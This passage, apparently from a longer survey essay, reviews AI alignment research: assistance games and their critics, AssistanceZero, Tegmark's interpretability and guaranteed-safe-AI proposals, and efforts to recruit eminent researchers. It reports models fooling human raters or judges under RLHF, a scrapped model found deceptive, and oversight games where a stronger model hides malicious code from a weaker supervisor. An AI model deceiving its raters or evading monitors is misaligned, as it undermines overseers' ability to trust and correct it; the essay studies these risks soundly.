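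The critics also doubt that people have a single consistent set of preferences for a machine to find. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a day its author spent writing and rewriting the article, which might seem to reveal a preference for writing and deleting articles. Somebody has to choose the rules by which a machine separates what people want from what they do. On this view, Russell has only moved the original problem, since designers must now get those rules right instead of the objective.

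Russell thought this understated the advance. He said that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down a correct algorithm is progress, even though it isn't the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that anyone had such a rule.

CHAI's researchers have since worked on how the model represents the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that also works when the human is not rational. The method lets a designer use a better theory of human error but does not supply one.

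*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even error-free behaviour can be ambiguous when people act as though they were alone. Suppose one goal requires going left and another allows going left or right. A machine that initially considers the two goals equally likely and sees the person go left once can raise the probability of the first goal only to two-thirds, however competent the person is. The paper analyses a remedy in which the person chooses actions that teach and the machine interprets them as teaching. The human in the office-supplies example taught in this way by making one paperclip and one staple.

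### Giving the objective to a neural network

The objection that matters most in practice is that the theory does not say how to train a modern AI system to play an assistance game. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it towards outputs that score well. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that this process has no natural place to insert "be uncertain about what people want". Yudkowsky objects more broadly that nobody knows how to give a trained network any chosen goal, even the goal of making staples if snow turns out to be purple and paperclips otherwise.

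Russell replied that this is a fact about deep learning rather than about AI, and that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people can program. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which uses a neural network to guide an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky granted that people can train such a program to pursue a simple goal in an artificial world whose rules they know completely. In the real world, he said, programmers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but they don't know how to make it pursue the actual paperclips.

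*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) builds on AlphaZero and presents assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the usual way of training chatbots, a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Such a model can earn a good rating by fooling the rater, and it has little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the user wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the user.

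Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting certain gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues set theirs in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human player sees a blueprint of the house, but both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air, which gives about 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or broken and lose a point for each wrong one.

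A standard training algorithm called PPO failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. It did slightly better with extra help, including a reward only for blocks it placed itself, and built about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

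AssistanceZero separates guessing the human's goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network has four outputs: promising actions, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each location, and a prediction of the human's next action. The program uses these to search through possible futures, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. It built 27% of the house when working with a simulated human on houses it had not seen in training, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

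The simulated human had to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested eight models of them. The two models that assumed near-optimal behaviour predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The model the researchers chose imitated the recorded players and added some planning. These results support the critics' complaint about rational models of people, but they also suggest that a modest amount of data can fix much of the problem for a narrow task.

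With that simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF, built about 3%. Sixteen real people each built a house alone and with three helpers, and rated the helpers out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

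AssistanceZero partly answers the neural-network complaint, since its block probabilities record the uncertainty that critics said had no natural place in a network. But the researchers could do this only because they could list every possibility in advance, ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. The true goal was always on the list and the reward was correct by construction, so the experiment doesn't test Carey's objection or Yudkowsky's. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full RLHF, the method that assistance games are supposed to replace, because it is hard to rate a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

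They also sketched how to train a chatbot this way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. It could still gain by fooling the judge, so the judge would have to be very good.

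### Results from 2026

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents. The hidden goal is a statement in ordinary language, and the agent can both talk to the user and act in an outside environment. Its method, REVOIR, judges a clarifying question by the value of the information it would provide. The users in its benchmarks are simulated, but the agent's model of the user differs from the simulator, so the benchmarks test at least a mild version of the wrong-model problem.

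In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The human sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only what the human does. They gave the first efficient algorithms that guarantee the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, though particular problems may be easier.

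### Russell's view in October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview published in The Information as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Russell said that in 2014 he had first used the term for aligning machines' goals with people's, and that he now regretted it. He said people had come to think the only solution was a perfectly aligned machine that knew exactly what they wanted, a goal he called unattainable.

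This is close to what Russell had argued since *Human Compatible*, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. He designed assistance games for machines that never fully know what people want. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because a machine may stop learning while it is uncertain and wrong.

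InternetUA reported that in the interview Russell criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for mandatory state certification of models before they reach the market. He compared the models with airliners, which cannot carry passengers without long trials and a safety certificate.

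## Max Tegmark: from cosmology to interpretability and provable safety

Max Tegmark finished a doctorate on the early universe in 1994 and spent the next two decades in cosmology. In January 2014 he published *Our Mathematical Universe*, a popular book proposing that physical reality is a mathematical structure. Two months later he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI.

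One co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, was also a cosmologist, at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He and Tegmark had already set up the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research on basic problems in physics. The others were Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher and Tegmark's wife. None of the five was an established AI researcher. The Future of Life Institute tried to bring in established researchers through conferences in 2015 and 2017 and grants in 2015. From 2023 it became widely known for its open letters.

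Tegmark had been warning about AI for about four years before he did much technical work on it. A biography on Edge lists him as president of the Future of Life Institute and author of *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book about AI, but still gives his field as precision cosmology. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro trace their approach to safety partly to "Intelligible Intelligence", a talk Tegmark gave at an AI conference in 2018. His group's papers on machine learning date from about the same time, roughly 25 years after his doctorate. The institute now describes his latest safety research as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, and guaranteed safe AI, which seeks proofs or numerical limits on risk.

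Tegmark thought physicists' habits would be useful. A physicist expects to find a simple law behind messy data, and a trained network may have learned simple rules that are hard to see among its millions of connections. Tegmark and Omohundro call the search for those rules "artificial neuroscience". Its advantage over ordinary neuroscience is that researchers can observe every neuron and connection, and can build simplified networks to study one effect at a time. Physicists also describe the same thing at several levels, such as a fluid, its molecules and their atoms, and estimate the error each simplification introduces. These methods might help people find out what a machine has learned and limit what it can do, but they don't help with Russell's problem of what goals a machine should have.

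### Finding formulas and facts inside networks

The group started with *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), a paper on symbolic regression, the problem of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the program trains a neural network to imitate the unknown function, then tests the network for simplifications common in physics. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their relative positions, so moving both by the same amount doesn't change it. If the program detects a symmetry like this, it can replace two variables with one. If the function splits into parts that depend on different variables, the program solves each part separately.

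The program recovered all 100 equations taken from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a famous university course, while earlier publicly available software found 71. On a harder set of physics problems, it raised the best success rate from 15% to 90%. Textbook equations are unusually likely to have the simplicity the program looks for. A follow-up, *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), used another kind of simplicity, which is that many formulas are built from smaller modules. Both programs were tools for science, not safety, but they showed that a neural network can do the learning and the result can still be a formula people can read.

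A language model contains far too much knowledge to fit into one formula, so the group looked for particular facts instead. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a model that learns only by predicting text forms anything like a map. They used Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They fed in the names of places, historical figures and artworks, along with news headlines, and recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each one. They then fitted a probe, here a weighted sum of that activity, to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of every other item. Finally, they tested the probe on items they had left out of the fitting.

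| Names | Number | R², smallest model | R², largest model | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
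| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

R² is the share of variation in the true answers that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The errors, which are for the largest model, are the proportion of names whose predictions land closer to the right answer than the correct name's prediction does, so guessing would score 0.5.

Even if the model stored only the country each place is in, a probe could score well by learning where the countries are and putting every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore repeated the fitting with whole countries, states or city boroughs left out. The error for world places more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, which the researchers called weak evidence that the model itself represents geography. For New York,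 the probe did little better than guessing. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so they looked for individual neurons that respond to place or time and tested the effect of interfering with them.

In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* checked how much of these scores could come from spelling alone. For example, a town whose name ends in "-grad" is probably not in Texas. Spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places. The probes recover 63–77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so the models hold geographical information beyond what the names reveal. The New York scores could come entirely from clues in the names, which leaves no support for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models may form detailed maps of single cities.

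The same method could in principle reveal something more important than a town's location, such as whether a model believes what it is telling a user. But even with such tools, people will not be able to check everything a very capable system does. One common plan is for weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise stronger ones, which then supervise even stronger ones.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues tried to measure how often weaker AI systems could successfully supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one player tries to defeat a supervisor, for example by hiding malicious code in a program. They then calculated the chance that supervision would succeed if the supervised system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, a gap that in chess means the stronger player wins about ten games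 in eleven. The chance was 52% in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. Games between 2025 models are a rough substitute for real oversight, so the exact figures matter little. But all four results are far less reliable than US rules require aircraft to be, with a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour of flight.

### Proof as a limit on what a machine can do

Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on mathematical proof instead, because even the most intelligent machine cannot do something that is provably impossible. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. The checker for MetaMath, a system for writing formal proofs, is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they did not trust, as long as they trusted the checker.

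Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would learn by whatever method works best, including neural networks, and other AI systems would then convert what they had learned into ordinary code. The AI would write each program with a proof that it meets a specification, and people would keep control of the specification. Computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would run only programs that had a valid proof. The conversion into code requires interpretability. AI Feynman does this conversion on a very small scale, and doing it for a language model would be far harder. Tegmark and Omohundro warned that a system able to write out all its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the ones they wanted to control, though a second AI that studied the first from outside might avoid this problem.

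In their subtitle, they call this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). They justify "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every world satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile machine may find it. This is right for a fully described computer with a finite number of states. It is less convincing for the physical world, because the property might fail only in some imaginary world that also satisfies the axioms. People would then have no guarantee of safety, but would not necessarily be in danger.

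Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a more modest version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, Tegmark, Russell, Bengio and David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had realised how similar their research agendas were. In this version the guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee can apply to its outputs.

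The guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system or its output meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

One example is a machine that makes DNA to order, which can help produce either medicines or biological weapons. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The specification would require the machine to refuse any sequence that could help make a pathogen or toxin, and would set the highest acceptable risk at, say, one in a million. When an AI system submits a sequence, the verifier uses the world model to calculate an upper limit on the risk. If that limit is below one in a million, the verifier issues a certificate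 and the machine makes the DNA. If the verifier cannot show that the risk is this low, the machine refuses, even if the sequence is harmless.

### Whether anyone can write down the world

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson made this case in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, quotes it in a reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. A proof about a DNA machine would likewise apply only to the machine and the biology in the model.

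Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that DNA machines should require a proof of safety for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Tegmark may find the idea more natural than his critics because he thinks physical reality is a mathematical structure. But even if he is right, nobody has a complete description of a human cell.

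An older objection, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are known to be accurate within certain limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. That is a good answer for physics, but biology has no comparable theory.

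They also accept that the world model may be wrong, and propose putting a limit on how often. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 100,000 guarantees a 99% chance of safety, but a rate of one in 1,000 guarantees only 37%. Nobody can prove what ε is, however. People would have to estimate it largely by testing, the method that guaranteed safe AI was supposed to improve on, and a hostile system would look for situations in which the model fails.

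Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI system needs a model that is good enough for only one plan, while the verifier needs one that covers every plan the system might try.

Ammann's better answer is that a model can be crude as long as all its errors are on the safe side. A model that only puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann says one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair would let the virus in. This test would also block some useful gene therapies.

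In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no sequence outside that list.

Both answers make the plan more practical by guaranteeing less. Ammann's test would stop a virus that can enter human cells, but it would miss a gene for a toxin. Omohundro's proof would contain no biology. It would give strong assurance that only approved DNA got through, but the safety of that DNA would depend on the board's judgement.

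Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied online that the approach depends on a measurable limit on the risk, not on eliminating it. That is true of the 2024 paper, but the 2023 paper gave grounds for the criticism by calling its plan "the only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem".

Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It works best for well-understood systems, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters talk about these narrow uses when asked whether the plan is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when explaining why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and been offered co-authorship, but called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a working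 demonstration.

### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, formal verification took so much skilled work that engineers used it only for small or critical programs. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that the best AI system proved 82.6% of MetaMath theorems, up from 56.5% in 2020, and predicted that machine learning was about to transform formal verification. They were right, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades.

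Software verification is moving the same way. In DafnyBench, a set of test problems that Tegmark helped create, an AI system receives a program and must add the annotations that a proof checker needs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the system must write both the program and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds a test in which the system must complete or repair proofs inside a large existing codebase.

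These advances greatly weaken the objection that verification costs too much. They also make the less ambitious parts of the plan realistic, such as a computer that provably can't be logged into without the right credentials, or a DNA machine that enforces Omohundro's list. Ammann thinks that verified software could end the contest between hackers and the people who fix bugs. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

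Better provers help much less with the world model and the specification. Mathematicians can choose their axioms, but a proof that a DNA sequence is safe has to start from claims about human cells, which only experiments can test. Ammann suggests that AI could help experts draft world models and find cases that a specification has missed, with people checking the results. As proofs become easier to produce, that checking is likely to become the slow and expensive part, because a prover works just as well on a specification that leaves out something people care about.

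## Planned efforts to win over eminent researchers

Tegmark tried to interest established AI researchers in AI safety before he did technical work on it himself. The theory behind this kind of outreach is that a few respected converts will bring in many others. For that to work, an organiser has to change an eminent researcher's mind instead of waiting for events to change it. Colleagues, students and donors then have to follow because they trust the convert more than they trust the organiser. The recruits' work also has to make AI safer, though most AI researchers have spent their careers making it more capable.

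There is some evidence that it matters who makes the case for AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites 2022 interviews in which machine-learning researchers preferred material by other machine-learning researchers. They also wanted it to be technical rather than philosophical, so a famous author alone would not meet their preferences.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

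The Future of Life Institute's opening event, at MIT in 2014, was a panel on the benefits and risks of technology. None of the speakers was an AI researcher. The reference entry *Future of Life Institute* lists them as a synthetic biologist, a geneticist, an economist, a physicist and Jaan Tallinn.

The Future of Life Institute's conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, by contrast, had mostly AI researchers as organisers. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included the three founders of DeepMind, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk also came, but researchers deciding whether to attend could see that leaders of their profession were among the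 hosts.

The meeting's stated aim was to find research that would maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. Russell gave an overview of the long-term future on the first morning, and the afternoon covered economics. The next morning's session was about when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers put off any discussion of what it would do. They did not reach "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, until late that afternoon. The last morning covered law, including who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Participants had long breaks on the beach. No journalists were present, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission.

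An open letter followed that month, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter came with a list of research priorities, which the Future of Humanity Institute says it helped write. The list covered near-term matters such as jobs and liability before the control of very capable machines. Researchers could therefore sign without believing that AI might cause human extinction, so their signatures are weak evidence that they had been won over.

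The letter brought in money. On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for a grant programme, and Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The Future of Life Institute also wrote that seeing this agreement moved him to give. This is the effect the theory predicted, though the person persuaded was a donor. But Musk was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as CSER (2015) noted when it announced the gift, so the letter almost certainly wasn't what first worried him. More likely it persuaded him that there were competent people to fund.

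The institute planned to award about $6 million in the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Fortune (2015) reported in July that 37 research groups had shared $7 million, four times what AI Impacts counted for almost the whole field in 2014. Some of the money went to groups that already worked on these risks. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million, roughly a fifth of the total, for Bostrom's institute and CSER.

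The second conference, Beneficial AI, took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the sceptical panel had met eight years earlier. It produced 23 principles, one of which calls for planning against existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. The 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But the two groups contained different people, so the contrast doesn't show how many had changed their minds. The institute's third conference, in 2019, had "AGI" in its title.

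### The dialogues with Chinese scientists

By 2023 some of the eminent scientists were themselves inviting others. That October, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao is a theoretical computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

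The dialogues follow a model older than AI safety. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can admit uncertainty more easily than politicians, and that meetings between scientists can make the subject less political. Fynn Heide co-wrote a guide to running such events, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which hosts them.

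| Dialogue | Date | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated international action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurance for advanced systems, and research on verifying safety claims |
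| Shanghai | July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that other countries can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London | 2026 | A declaration that addressed loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems |

The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two companies that build large models. The next day the scientists took their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. That is the organisers' account, and officials can politely express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

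In February 2025 China set up its own AI safety institute, CnAISDA. Its leading figures include Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all of whom had signed statements at the dialogues. Carnegie Endowment (2025), however, traces the institute to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s, and to years of work by people inside China's policy world. The dialogues seem to have put worried people in touch with one another and given them a common text to show their governments. They did not convert Yao, since he helped to start them.

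Those contacts have lasted. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report linked to a meeting that May. But according to a 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, experts already discuss many of the technical questions at such meetings, and the main obstacle to cooperation between the two governments is now political. Scientists have less influence over political obstacles than over technical ones.

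### Interviews and workshops

None of these conferences measured whether it changed anyone's mind. Vael Gates came closer in February and March 2022, in the same interviews that found a preference for technical material. Gates asked 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including whether machines would be hard to align and whether they would resist being switched off. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five on recommendation. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

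That is a large effect for one interview, and it can't be due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't release until November. But the interviewees were judging their own change of mind, which doesn't necessarily lead to a change in career. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn reports that even academics who agreed that the problem was very big and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. He found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, though they varied a lot. Gates's sample was a cross-section of the field, so the 51% may be too optimistic for the senior people the theory depends on.

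Hobbhahn advised starting with a technical problem and leaving extinction for later, much as the Puerto Rico organisers had done. The Alignment Workshops, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI runs for academics and other researchers, fit that advice. In his slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Vincent Conitzer lists questions from the December 2025 workshop in San Diego. One was whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Specialists in any field discuss questions like this, which suggests that the workshops now serve people who are already persuaded.

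### Paying famous mathematicians

The cruder idea of paying the cleverest people alive to work on alignment circulated for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk. The usual example was Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Colbourn (2023) gave the most detailed version of the idea in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. The plan was to pay Fields medallists and people of similar standing about $5 million each for a year's work, whether or not they produced results. They would start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one week talking to alignment researchers. Colbourn took the plan privately to funders and organisations, but none of them tried even the retreat.

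Yudkowsky had already objected that "legible geniuses from other fields" would not know where the real difficulties were. Alignment ideas can't be tested as quickly as mathematical proofs, so researchers from other fields might be unable to tell good work from bad, and their funders couldn't tell either. Colbourn replied that this was a reason to run the experiment, and that existing alignment researchers could choose whom to invite. Letting them choose would not make alignment ideas any quicker to test.

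People also disagreed about whether money would tempt such researchers. Yudkowsky's advisers told him that nobody could pay mathematicians of Tao's rank to work on problems that didn't interest them. Colbourn pointed out that Huawei had hired four Fields medallists, but conceded that their work there was still close to their earlier research.

By 2026 mathematicians were changing jobs without any such scheme. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post from that year, an academic mathematician reported that eminent colleagues were leaving for OpenAI without having thought about existential risk "for five minutes". The author mainly wanted to reach them before they joined a lab, and thought persuading them not to go would be much easier than turning them into alignment researchers. About 20 friends, colleagues and students had come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5% after private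 conversations, but the author doubted that this would work on strangers because it relied on existing trust.

Another mathematician answered with *Math for AI Safety*, which invites other mathematicians to work on AI safety and comes with more than 100 pages of open problems generated by AI models. MIRI had tried something similar between about 2012 and 2014, presenting alignment as a set of mathematical puzzles. Several people in the discussion thought many such problems were too vague or too hard to make progress on.

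### Whether outreach caused the known turns

Organisers can point to a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people working in the field, cited in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey left out people who encountered such a project and did not enter the field. It is also weak evidence about eminent scientists, who are a tiny part of the workforce.

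The best-known cases offer less evidence that such efforts work. Russell was already convinced by 2013, before he and Tegmark helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Neither Bengio nor Hinton is named under the conference's group photograph, and both say that the abilities of recent AI systems changed their minds in 2023. Colbourn's fellowship never existed, so it can't account for Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI, announced in July 2026.

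Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is the clearest success. Early in 2022 he wrote that it would take an irresistible technical problem to draw him into alignment. Commenters on his blog then asked what it would take to get him to work on it, and he accepted an offer from Jan Leike of OpenAI. According to Colbourn, a serious offer was enough. However, Aaronson had known about alignment for years, so the offer mainly changed what he worked on.

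Outreach may also have had a slower effect that these accounts miss. A researcher startled by a new model in 2023 could find a detailed argument for why it was dangerous, and colleagues who had already signed a letter or statement. Hobbhahn found that conversations with academics became easier over the years, and thought this might be because of progress in AI or because he had become more senior. If AI progress was the main cause, it would have alarmed researchers even without the conferences, which prepared them to interpret it.

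### Objections and replies

Some people in the field distrust this approach because it teaches people to defer to prestige. They argue that people who need a famous name before they will listen will seldom think clearly about the problem. A related argument in the 2026 mathematicians' discussion is that the most far-sighted people joined early, so the field's average judgement falls as others join. One reply was that average judgement matters little if newcomers follow the people with the best judgement. That only works if newcomers can recognise those people, and a mathematics prize is a poor guide to who has good judgement about AI safety.

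Focusing on eminent researchers also leaves out the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the field for long preferring closed meetings to public argument, as though a small group of clever people could save the world without anyone's permission. The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly, which is a fair reason to close a weekend meeting but doesn't justify avoiding public argument for a decade. Advocates have since addressed the public too, for example through the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023.

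Clumsy outreach can also put people off. In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. posted a draft email urging Tao to work on alignment and asked for reasons not to send it. Readers found it pushy and warned that Tao already ignored a stream of cranks who told him how to spend his time. They argued that each bad approach would leave less patience for a better one, and suggested that academics he had reason to trust should write instead. P. shelved the email after hearing that someone better placed would try.

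The most serious danger is that a recruit will speed up AI development. Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who both appear in the Puerto Rico photograph, helped to found OpenAI that December. The conference may have had nothing to do with it, but people who come to believe that AI will be immensely powerful have a reason to build it as well as to fear it. Colbourn conceded that this risk might be reason enough to reject the plan, and cited OpenAI as a precedent. His remedy was to ask each recruit for a research plan before paying for a full year, and to continue only with those who were clearly working on existential risk. The fellowship's money and prestige might also attract more investment in advanced AI, but Colbourn thought this effect could be small because investment was already so high.

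## Yoshua Bengio: from deep learning to LawZero

Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments for AI safety for more than a decade before he acted on them. He had read some of the literature, and one of his students, David Krueger, had made the case to him. In 2019 he read and assessed a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. In his August 2023 blog post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but hadn't absorbed what it meant for his own career. His research plans didn't change, even though outreach can hardly hope for better than one eminent AI researcher carefully reading another's case.

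### What he believed before 2023

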